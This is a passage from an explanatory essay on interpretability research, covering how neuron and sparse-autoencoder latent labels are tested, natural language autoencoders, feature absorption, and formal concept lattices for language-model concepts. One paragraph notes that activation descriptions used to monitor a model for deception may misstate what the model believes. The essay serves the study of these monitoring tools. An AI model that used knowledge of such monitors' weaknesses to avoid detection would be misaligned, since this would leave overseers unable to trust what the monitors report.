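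The first label is also ambiguous. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that a label of the form "a general concept, specifically a narrower one" leaves open whether the neuron should respond to the rest of the general concept. They also found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the neuron labels they examined. The GPT-3.5 label has this form and contains "related to", so it is unclear whether it predicts that the latent is active on chemistry.

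A researcher can separate the readings by writing inputs on which they disagree.

| New input | "Academic disciplines", read broadly | "Philosophy" | Words built on "philos" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job advertisement from a chemistry department | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A summary of Kant's argument against lying that never uses the word "philosophy" | Active | Active | Inactive |
| A football coach describing his "attacking philosophy" | Inactive | Doubtful | Active |
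| A review of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The Neuronpedia page also lists the tokens that the latent promotes most. The top four are "ophical", "ophers", "opher" and "ophy", which all complete words beginning with "philos". The next six include "philosopher", "Socrates" and "philosophy", and no other discipline appears in the top ten. The list favours the second label over the first, though only as a description of the latent's effects. It also gives some support to the spelling hypothesis, since a latent active on the fragment "philos" would help predict the rest of the word, but "Socrates" is weak evidence against that hypothesis.

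Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, carried out this kind of elimination on a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They first noticed the latent on a line of Python that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on misspellings in ordinary English, so it did not detect typos in general. The latent was also active on division by zero and invalid function inputs, where nothing is misspelled. They labeled it "code error" but noted that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error. When they forced the latent to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message.

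Each step in that sequence tested a rival label that the earlier examples had not ruled out. More than one concept still fits the results. For example, "code error" and "code that a competent reviewer would reject" might agree on every program anyone thinks to test.

### Testing labels against new inputs

A label can fit every example in a sample because of how the researcher chose the sample. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for BERT, a Google language model. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of several neurons in its final layer. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported events. In the novels, they described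 characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label and no evidence against it.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top sentences for some direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of sentences drawn at random. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. More troublingly, both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions in the model's activation space, about the same rate as for neurons.

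The researchers attribute this partly to the shape of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences have similar activations and each collection occupies its own region. Within one collection, the ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic. A readable pattern among top examples is thus weak evidence that a direction represents anything. Later autoencoder latents do better than neurons in direct comparisons. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found that randomly chosen latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. But Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 result that automated labelling scores can be high even for random structure.

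Huang and colleagues tested labels from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each label by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, whose labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For each neuron, they put phrases that fitted the label into sentences and checked whether the phrases activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the label.

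The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003". The original score was almost no help in predicting which labels would do well, with a correlation of −0.1.

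Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The error will show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages do, the probability of that is

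1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

which is about half a percent when one passage in a thousand contains "2001". The test has to look for text that fits the label, since text that activates the neuron will rarely expose a label that is too broad.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. In one task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers replace the values of some neurons with the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer "2001". For most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, and choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens worked far better. They found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. The test used neurons in an old model, and researchers no longer expect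 each neuron to hold one concept, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate labels are today. But the flaw in the scoring would affect labels for any kind of unit.

They observe that "years between 2000 and 2003" seems to refer to abstract objects, but a language model deals only with strings, so they treat the meaning of a label as a set of strings, here including "2000" and "the year before 2002". This makes the label testable by making its meaning an extension. It also limits their test for an intensional reading, because two labels that pick out the same strings get the same score, however different they are as concepts.

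### Testing labels against outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels written from activating text with labels written from effects on the model's output. They sampled about 12,000 neurons and autoencoder latents from four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For each, GPT-4o mini wrote one label from the text that activated it most, one from its top-scoring tokens in the vocabulary, and one from the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified it.

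The researchers then tested every label in two ways. In the first test, another language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the second, the researchers had the model under study write text while they amplified the unit, and again while they amplified each of two random units. A judging model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

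Labels from activating text did better on the first test, and labels from effects did better on the second. The gap varied between models and was 15 to 30 percentage points at its largest. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests. One of their latents shows why. It was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Someone who saw only the inputs would label it "business competition", and someone who saw only the outputs would label it "war". Together, the inputs and outputs suggest war as a way of talking about rivalry, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

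One could say that the latent has a single content, the metaphor, which both labels describe badly, or that it detects one thing and causes another, so that no single concept is its content. Each label may pass the test that suits it, but the two tests can't show which interpretation is right. The first test is also lenient. Both labels would probably pass it for the GPT-2 latent, because five sentences about academic disciplines are likely to include one about philosophy, and that sentence alone could raise the average.

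### Letting a model describe its own activations

All these methods produce a label for one direction at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that turns a whole activation into a paragraph. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads z and tries to produce h again. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

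‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained by the reconstructor's output, AR(z). This fraction is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

The formula doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. When the researchers began from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained it on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then added a penalty for drifting from that style. The summarising model never saw the activations. The researchers told it to imagine what a language model would be attending to at that point, so the method begins from a guess about content, made from the input.

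The researchers checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the description's meaning rather than its exact wording. But many of the descriptions' claims were false. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. Deleting a false but related claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one.

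Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this pattern is to be expected if reconstruction rewards closeness rather than truth. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second half could then be false without being penalised, provided its wording did not move the reconstructed vector far. They compare this to Kripke's example of a stick in Paris whose length once fixed what "one metre" referred to without giving the phrase's meaning. On their view, a description can similarly pick out an activation (the vehicle) while getting its role (the content) wrong.

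Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. In a second experiment, the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. The researchers conclude that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose.

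Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but not that this makes it a belief. The state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer, and steering would have the same effect in each case. The experiments support a label such as "even numbers are rewarded" for what the state is about, but not the claim that the model believes it. Someone who uses such descriptions to monitor a model for deception would be relying on the claim about belief.

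It is also unclear whether longer training makes the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour as training continued, but also included more unsupported details. Chen slowed the growth of these details by training on the whole range of activations compatible with a description instead of a single one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that results on all its tests improved early in training, but that extended training could make some auditing results worse.

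### When a latent misses its own instances

Most checks on autoencoder labels ask whether the concept is present when the latent is active, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity. Sensitivity is whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. They found this harder to measure and made only a basic check of it. A latent can be highly specific and still be inactive for many of the things its label covers.

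In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a systematic way for this to happen, which they named feature absorption. They studied latents that seemed to track the first letter of a word. One such latent might be active on words beginning with "s" but unexpectedly inactive on a particular one, such as "short", because another latent specific to "short" represented the first letter instead.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective helps to explain why. For each active latent, it adds a penalty equal to the latent's activation times the length of its direction. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with s" and one for the word itself. Two latents, each with activation 1, can rebuild the vector with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One latent whose direction is the sum of the two can rebuild it equally well with a penalty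 of √2, about 1.41. Since "short" always begins with "s", merging the two directions in the latent for "short" and leaving the general latent off lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

A researcher who reads the top examples will label the general latent "words beginning with s", and every example will fit. But the latent is actually active on something like "words beginning with s, except 'short' and a few others", which no one would offer as a concept. The researcher could keep the label and treat the exceptions as autoencoder errors. This is reasonable if the model represents the first letter of "short" in the usual way and only the autoencoder divides it oddly. But the label then describes a direction in the model rather than when the latent is active.

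The same thing could happen to the GPT-2 latent. If another latent specialises in Socrates and has absorbed the philosophy direction, latent 5417 might be inactive on a passage about his trial. That would count against "philosophy" as a description of when latent 5417 is active, but it would not show that GPT-2 does not associate Socrates with philosophy.

### Latents that respond across languages and images

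The candidate labels for a latent often include both a word and the thing it stands for, as with the neuron that might represent either the colour blue or the English word "blue". Templeton and colleagues found latents for which the word is a poor candidate. The strongest activations of one latent were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. This latent also had the highest average activation of any latent when they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several other languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. It was active on pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

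Forcing the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature's weaker activations were less specific, and some occurred on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

Later work at Anthropic found that only some of the features a model uses to answer a question are shared across languages. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features, for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages. Other features were specific to one language and helped determine the language of the answer.

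These results rule out labels that name a particular string, such as "the phrase 'Golden Gate Bridge'", but they don't show that the remaining content is an intension. The Russian sentence, the Greek sentence and the photograph differ in words and form, and the most obvious thing they share is the bridge itself. Someone who thinks a representation's content is the object it refers to would have predicted the same result.

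## Defining a concept by its attributes instead of its instances

A researcher who does not want to say that the content of the Golden Gate Bridge latent is the bridge itself needs another way to state that content. An obvious way is to list attributes, so that "bird" means having feathers and a beak and laying eggs, regardless of which animals fit that description. Formal concept analysis, which the mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced in 1982, defines every concept by both its attributes and its instances. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses it to argue that language models represent concepts intensionally, that is, by their attributes.

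### Objects, attributes and two maps between them

Formal concept analysis starts from a table whose rows are a set of objects G and whose columns are a set of attributes M. A mark in a cell shows that the object has the attribute. Here is a table for four animals.

| | Feathers | Beak | Eggs | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Penguin | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Bat | | | | ✓ |
| Salmon | | | ✓ | |

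Two maps connect the rows with the columns. For a set of objects A and a set of attributes B,

A′ = the attributes that every object in A has

B′ = the objects that have every attribute in B

For example, {eagle, penguin}′ is {feathers, beak, eggs}, and mapping that set back gives {eagle, penguin} again. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, where A is its extent and B is its intent. The set {eagle, salmon} is not an extent, because the two animals share only "eggs", and mapping "eggs" back gives the penguin as well.

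The extents of the formal concepts are the sets of objects marked in each column, all the overlaps between these sets, and the set of all objects. The "eggs" column gives {eagle, penguin, salmon}, "flight" gives {eagle, bat}, and "feathers" and "beak" both give {eagle, penguin}. The "flight" set shares only the eagle with each of the others, which adds {eagle}, and the remaining overlaps give nothing new. The set of all objects is the fifth extent. Applying the first map to each extent gives its intent.

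| Extent | Intent | An ordinary name |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle, penguin, bat, salmon | (none) | Animal |
| Eagle, penguin, salmon | Eggs | Egg-laying animal |
| Eagle, bat | Flight | Flying animal |
| Eagle, penguin | Feathers, beak, eggs | Bird |
| Eagle | Feathers, beak, eggs, flight | Flying bird |

The names are not part of the theory. A concept lies below another if its extent is contained in the other's or, equivalently, if its intent contains the other's. Any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept below both, and a join, the most specific concept above both. Mathematicians call an ordering with this property a lattice. Each table has exactly one concept lattice, and *Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) states that the construction has no parameters to choose.

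Meets and joins only partly resemble "and" and "or". The meet of "egg-laying animal" and "flying animal" contains only the eagle, so its intent includes feathers and a beak, although neither original concept's intent does. The join of "bird" and "flying animal" has to contain the eagle, the penguin and the bat. These share no attribute, so the join is the top concept, which also includes the salmon.

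"Feathers" and "beak" have identical columns, so every formal concept with one of them in its intent also has the other, and the table doesn't determine whether the fourth concept is about feathers or beaks. Adding a turtle, which has a beak and lays eggs but has no feathers, would separate the two attributes by giving them different extensions, and would create a sixth concept with the intent {beak, eggs}. In a table of triangles, no additional row could separate "equilateral" from "equiangular", because every triangle with one attribute has the other.

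In general, two formal concepts with the same extent A also have the same intent, A′, so they are the same concept. Within a table, intents therefore cannot support the finer-than-extension claim. They also give little support to the no-instances claim. Suppose we add a column for "horn" and leave it empty. "Horned egg-layer" and "horned flier" then both have an empty extent. An empty set of animals contains nothing that lacks an attribute, so it counts as sharing all of them. Both descriptions therefore lead to the same concept, which has no objects and every attribute, and so would descriptions of unicorns and centaurs.

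### Categories as sets of tokens

In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues gave an exact definition of what it is for a direction to represent a concept. A language model assigns the next token y, given the text x, a probability

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the model's vector for the text and γ(y) is its vector for the token. After a change of coordinates that leaves these probabilities as they were, a direction represents an attribute if adding any positive multiple of it to the text's vector makes the attribute more likely and leaves the probabilities of causally unrelated attributes unchanged. This works for contrasts such as male and female, which researchers can study through pairs of words like "king" and "queen".

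"Animal" has no such opposite. Park and colleagues extended the account in 2025, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises the result. A feature without an opposite is a vector with a fixed length as well as a direction. A category is the solid shape whose corners are the vectors of its members, typically a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). They also found that hierarchies, such as birds within animals, correspond to vectors at right angles.

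The right angles have more than one possible explanation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives nearly perpendicular vectors for unrelated concepts from a simplified model of how text is generated. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry of hierarchies, in which broad divisions of a taxonomy separate before fine ones, to how often words appear near each other. The same pattern appears in word2vec, a much simpler method for turning words into vectors, and the pattern does not require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular.

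Park and colleagues identify "animal" with a set of tokens that includes "predator", "bird" and "dog". Xiong objects that this extensional view of concepts "overlooks their intensional nature", meaning the attributes that make something an animal. He also says that it makes inclusion, intersection and union between concepts hard to interpret. This second objection is weaker, since one set of tokens can contain or overlap with another, and formal concept analysis itself can order concepts by their extents.

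### From directions to a lattice

Xiong gives each attribute m a direction ℓ_m and a threshold τ_m, and each object g a vector v_g. The degree to which the object has the attribute is

P(g has m) = σ(α(v_g · ℓ_m − τ_m))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α sets how sharp the boundary is. Choose a confidence level δ, put a mark in the table wherever P is at least δ, and formal concept analysis produces a lattice. Xiong's main theorem states that this always works.

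The construction always works because any table of marks has a concept lattice, even one filled in at random, so its success doesn't depend on anything in language models. The formula only sets the cut-off, since P is at least δ exactly when v_g · ℓ_m is at least τ_m + (1/α) ln(δ/(1 − δ)). In the appendix, Xiong acknowledges that the theorem is "a standard FCA result" once the marks are fixed. Evidence that models organise concepts in a particular lattice has to come from how well the marks and the ordering match those of real concepts.

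The geometric picture is still useful. A direction and a threshold define a flat boundary, and the objects that have the attribute lie on one side of it, in what geometers call a half-space. If the directions are linearly independent, so that no direction is a combination of the others, one can shift all the object vectors by the same amount and make every boundary pass through the origin. A concept with the set of attributes Y is then the region where all the half-spaces overlap:

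R(Y) = {v : v · ℓ_m ≥ 0 for every m in Y}

Real boundaries are not clean, so Xiong uses a graded version. The profile π_C of a concept C lists the average projection of C's vectors onto each attribute direction, rescaled so that the whole list has length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), with φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

where both sums run over the attributes. It is a weighted average of how well A satisfies each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are prominent in B. Take two attributes, feathers and hunting. Let "bird" have the profile (1, 0), "eagle" (0.71, 0.71) and "horse" (−1, 0). The score for an eagle being a kind of bird is then 0.67, for a bird being a kind of eagle 0.62, and for a horse being a kind of bird 0.35. The order is right, but the first two are close. With a hundred attributes sharing a total length of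 1, most projections are small and the scores lie nearer to one half.

Xiong's definition of the meet of two concepts combines their attributes, as formal concept analysis requires, but the graded formula doesn't seem to agree with it. For each attribute, the formula gives the meet the smaller of the two concepts' projections and the join the larger. Something that belongs to both "flying animal" and "egg-laying animal" must have both attributes, so the meet's profile should be high wherever either concept's profile is high. Taking the smaller value keeps only what the two concepts have in common, which describes their join. The published examples of joins are still broader than those of meets, so the experiments may not have used the formula as printed.

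### What the experiments found

Xiong took concepts from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and records which things are kinds of which others. The concepts came from five domains: animals (7,342 objects), plants (7,704), food (2,506), events (1,009) and cognition (2,802). WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong asked GPT-4o to propose between 60 and 184 for each domain, such as "can fly" and "has fur", and then to mark which objects had them. Xiong used these marks as the correct answers.

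Each object's vector was the model's final hidden state for the object's name, averaged over the name's tokens and then over synonyms, so "German shepherd" and "alsatian" contributed to one vector. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work arguing that a concept consists of relations that remain stable across contexts. A single vector for a word outside any sentence could miss those relations.

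Xiong found the attribute directions by linear discriminant analysis:

ℓ_m = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the objects with and without the attribute, Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the two groups' covariances (how their vectors spread out in each direction), and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average projections.

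The first test checked whether the directions and thresholds reproduced GPT-4o's marks, and the second checked whether the inclusion score recovered WordNet's "is a kind of" relation. The table gives F1 scores in percent for LLaMA 3.1 8B, next to a random baseline and one that uses only averages.

| Domain | Marks: random | Marks: averages | Marks: fitted | Hierarchy: random | Hierarchy: averages | Hierarchy: fitted |
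|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

On the first test, the fitted directions also did best for Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B in every domain. On the second, they did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. The exception was Mistral on plants, where they scored 57.1 and the averages scored 60.5. Xiong nevertheless describes the advantage as consistent. Larger LLaMA models, up to 70 billion parameters, improved a little on physical domains and much more on events and cognition.

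Xiong also tested meets and joins on 200 pairs of concepts per domain, ranking candidate concepts and recording where the correct one placed. His method outperformed both baselines. His examples of joins look sensible, with "avian" and "songbird" ranked highest for "sparrow" and "robin". The meets are harder to accept. For "horse" and "zebra", the top candidates are "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare". Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so an exact meet would be empty, and the method seems to have returned words close to "horse".

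### How far the account is intensional

The formula for ℓ_m uses only the vectors of the objects with the attribute and those of the objects without it, so two attributes that have the same objects get the same direction and threshold. Directions fitted to the animal table would be identical for "feathers" and "beak", and only GPT-4o's column headings would distinguish them. A direction that Xiong fits for "has feathers" in WordNet could likewise be a direction for "is a bird", since the two sets of animals are nearly the same. Labels based on activating text are underdetermined in the same way. An attribute here is still a label on a set of examples, so Xiong has moved the problem from concepts to the attributes that define them.

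Using GPT-4o to mark the table is another problem, because it learned from text, as the tested models did. If they share a mistaken belief about which plants are edible, GPT-4o will mark it as correct. The test measures how well a tested model agrees with GPT-4o, and only indirectly whether either is right about plants.

It is also unclear how much of the score the fitting procedure contributes, since a probe can do well by memorising words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, correct for this by subtracting the score of a second probe trained on labels assigned to words at random. Xiong mentions a training set but does not say how he divided the objects. With 1,009 events and vectors with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can usually match any labelling of those same events, even a random one. The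 score of 71.5 on events is low enough to suggest that he tested the probe on new objects or that the fitting was heavily constrained. A random-label control would show how much of the score comes from the fitting.

The hierarchy results have a rival explanation too. The work on word2vec suggests that taxonomies are reflected in which words occur together. If so, a model's vectors for "eagle" and "bird" would be related in a way that matches WordNet whether or not the model represents birds by their attributes. The fitted directions did better than plain averages, so they pick out something useful, but it could be the taxonomic group itself.

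Unlike an ordinary table, the half-space picture can distinguish between concepts that have no instances. Formal concept analysis merges all descriptions that fit nothing, but R(Y) is a region of the vector space and can exist even if no word's vector falls inside it. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, every combination of attributes has a region, so "horned egg-layer" and "horned flier" would occupy different ones. This resembles Carnap's account, with possible activation vectors in place of possible worlds. It also has the same limit, because attributes that no labelled object separates still share one boundary.

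Some concepts may not correspond to directions with thresholds. Xiong notes this possibility for the months of the year, which form a cycle.

### Letting the model supply the table

An earlier paper, *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025), marks the table without using another model. It studies masked language models such as BERT, which learn by predicting hidden words. One of its prompts is "___ is an animal that can ___". The researchers fill one blank with an attribute, read off the probability that the model gives each animal for the other, and repeat this for several wordings. They take the average or maximum across wordings, rescale the logarithms of the results to run from 0 to 1, and put a mark wherever the value exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Formal concept analysis then turns the table into a lattice.

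Xiong and Staab consider whether a model might acquire concepts from explicit definitions or by picking up the attributes of things from many ordinary sentences. They favour the second explanation, partly because a concept can be in the lattice without having a name. English has no common word for birds that both swim and hunt, but such birds share attributes and therefore form a formal concept. Xiong and Staab treat naming as a separate step. The intent could therefore be a meaning that someone states before choosing a label, provided that the attribute words are already understood.

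They report that tests on three new datasets support their hypothesis. But a model may give "eagle" a higher probability than "osprey" because "eagle" is the more common word, so a mark based on these probabilities would partly reflect word frequency. The lattice also depends on the probability threshold for a mark, since raising the threshold removes marks.

Researchers who want to know what attributes a network uses can instead build the lattice into its training. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, using a lattice made from a table of classes and attributes. They trained the early layers to predict general attributes, such as those that cats and tigers share with dogs, and the later layers to predict more specific ones. They know which attribute each unit learned to predict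 because they chose it, but this method doesn't help with a model that somebody else trained without a lattice.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, take the attributes from the model itself. Their objects are inputs, their attributes are the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and an input has an attribute if that latent is active on it. They define a concept as a set of inputs because researchers already label latents by looking at the examples that activate them. They therefore present their account as extensional, although they use the same mathematics as Xiong. An intent in their lattice is a list of latents, and its meaning is not stated until someone has labelled each latent.

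### Testing the nodes of a lattice on new tokens

Zhang and colleagues applied this to 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 168,964 tokens labelled by spelling. Every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s", so they knew the correct hierarchy in advance. They found the exact maps of formal concept analysis useless here because a latent rarely covers every token of a concept, so almost every concept had no latents in its intent. They instead took a concept's node to be the smallest set of tokens that activates a single latent and includes at least 70% of the concept. They note that some of the structure under the exact definition is "guaranteed by the mathematics", and do not count it as a finding.

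Only 5% of the nodes for letters matched their letter. Another 55% held nearly all the tokens that begin with the letter but were typically 2.7 times as large as that set. The node for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox", so the latent seems to track something like "b near the start". 61% of the nodes passed a less demanding check, that a letter's node not fully contain any other letter, so that check would have missed this.

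They also tested whether a description of a node holds for new tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 saw 30 tokens from inside a set and 30 from outside it, matched for length and frequency, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, it saw only the rule and chose which new tokens fit it. A rule for "b" had an F1 score of 0.93 on a held-out sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample had a fixed number of tokens from each group, but most of the vocabulary lies outside the node, so an overly broad rule lets in many more wrong tokens there. The model could write a rule for 79% of a random selection of latents, but only 26% passed a held-out test.

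Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the lattice preserves relations between human concepts. They tested 58,104 pairs in which one concept contains another, as "s" contains "st". The smaller concept's node lay strictly inside the larger one's in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, the two concepts had the same node. The lattice had merged concepts with different extensions, such as "words beginning with wa" and "words beginning with w", so its divisions are no finer than extension and can be coarser. In another 29%, neither node contained the other. The node for "tw" could end up under the node for "w", because the "w" latent is active on tokens with a "w" near the start. When the researchers replaced the two-letter groups with random sets of the same size, only 1.4% of pairs had nodes where neither contained the other, compared with 27% for the real groups.

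Starting from the latents gave better results. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lie under a latent for news media. When the broader latent in a pair was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of pairs passed a test of whether the narrower latent was a kind of the broader one. When the broader latent was active on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% passed, and 87% of the narrower latents lie under a latent that active. Most of the order in the lattice therefore does not express "is a kind of". In a separate experiment on artificial clusters of points, the autoencoders' regions formed a hierarchy because of where the clusters lay, even though the labels contained none. Finding an order among latents is therefore not enough to show that the model has a hierarchy of concepts.

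An autoencoder's settings also affect how often a general latent is active alongside narrower ones. In one series of autoencoders, a latent for a letter was active in 41% of the cases where a narrower latent within that letter was active. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised this to 91% and then 99%, by which point the letter's latent was responding to about nine letters. The results also support revising the usual account of feature absorption. Of 7,067 latents that took over instances from a more general latent, none lay below that latent in the lattice, and about half of their tokens did not begin with the letter. One that took over many "s" tokens was active on "st" anywhere in a word, including "isStatic". On this evidence, absorption is an overlap between two concepts whose boundaries the model draws differently from people.

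Meets of latents, the sets of tokens on which two latents are both active, came closest to producing new concepts from old ones. The researchers tested 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 31% of the pairs, a rule described the meet well, with a held-out F1 above 0.7. The meet of a latent for names of ancient peoples and places and a latent for words meaning "outdated" consisted of words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". A language model's judgment of whether a meet captured what the two latents shared did not predict whether its rule would pass that threshold.

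Even a good rule did not lead back to the meet it described. For the 37 meets with good rules, Zhang and colleagues collected all the tokens the rule accepted and looked up the node for that set. On average, only 19% of the node's tokens fitted the rule. One rule described a meet as farming terms, but the node for "farming terms" belonged to a latent for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

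## Testing whether a model separates different descriptions of the same thing

Labels, probes and lattices all start from sets of examples, so they cannot separate two concepts that are true of the same things. To test whether a model's concepts are finer-grained than the sets of things they apply to, a researcher has to start with two expressions that pick out the same thing and check whether the model treats them as different in content.

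The usual example comes from the Superman comics, where Lois Lane doesn't know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent. "Lois believes that Superman is a hero" is true, but "Lois believes that Clark Kent is a hero" may be false. "Lois believes that ... is a hero" is an opaque context, because replacing one name with another for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true.

### Why different vectors prove little

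A language model has different vectors for any two strings, whether they are "Superman" and "Clark Kent" or "sofa" and "couch". A vector carries information about an expression's spelling, the words likely to come next and the kind of text it appears in. "Clark Kent" probably occurs near "newspaper" more often than "Superman" does, and that alone would make their vectors differ, even if the two names meant the same thing to the model.

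Synonyms provide a baseline. If a model's representations of "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are no further apart than its representations of "sofa" and "couch", the distance between them is no reason to attribute different contents to them. Paraphrases provide a baseline for whole sentences.

The researcher also needs evidence that the model represents one man under both names. Roughly, the hypothesis is that an activation divides like this:

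activation = part for the object + part for the way of presenting it + part for the wording + the rest

The claim that a model represents "Superman" and "Clark Kent" as different descriptions of one person requires one part of its activations to be the same for both names and different for other people. Another part must differ between the two names by more than the wording explains. Real activations may not divide so neatly. And if the model doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, two different states may simply represent two people.

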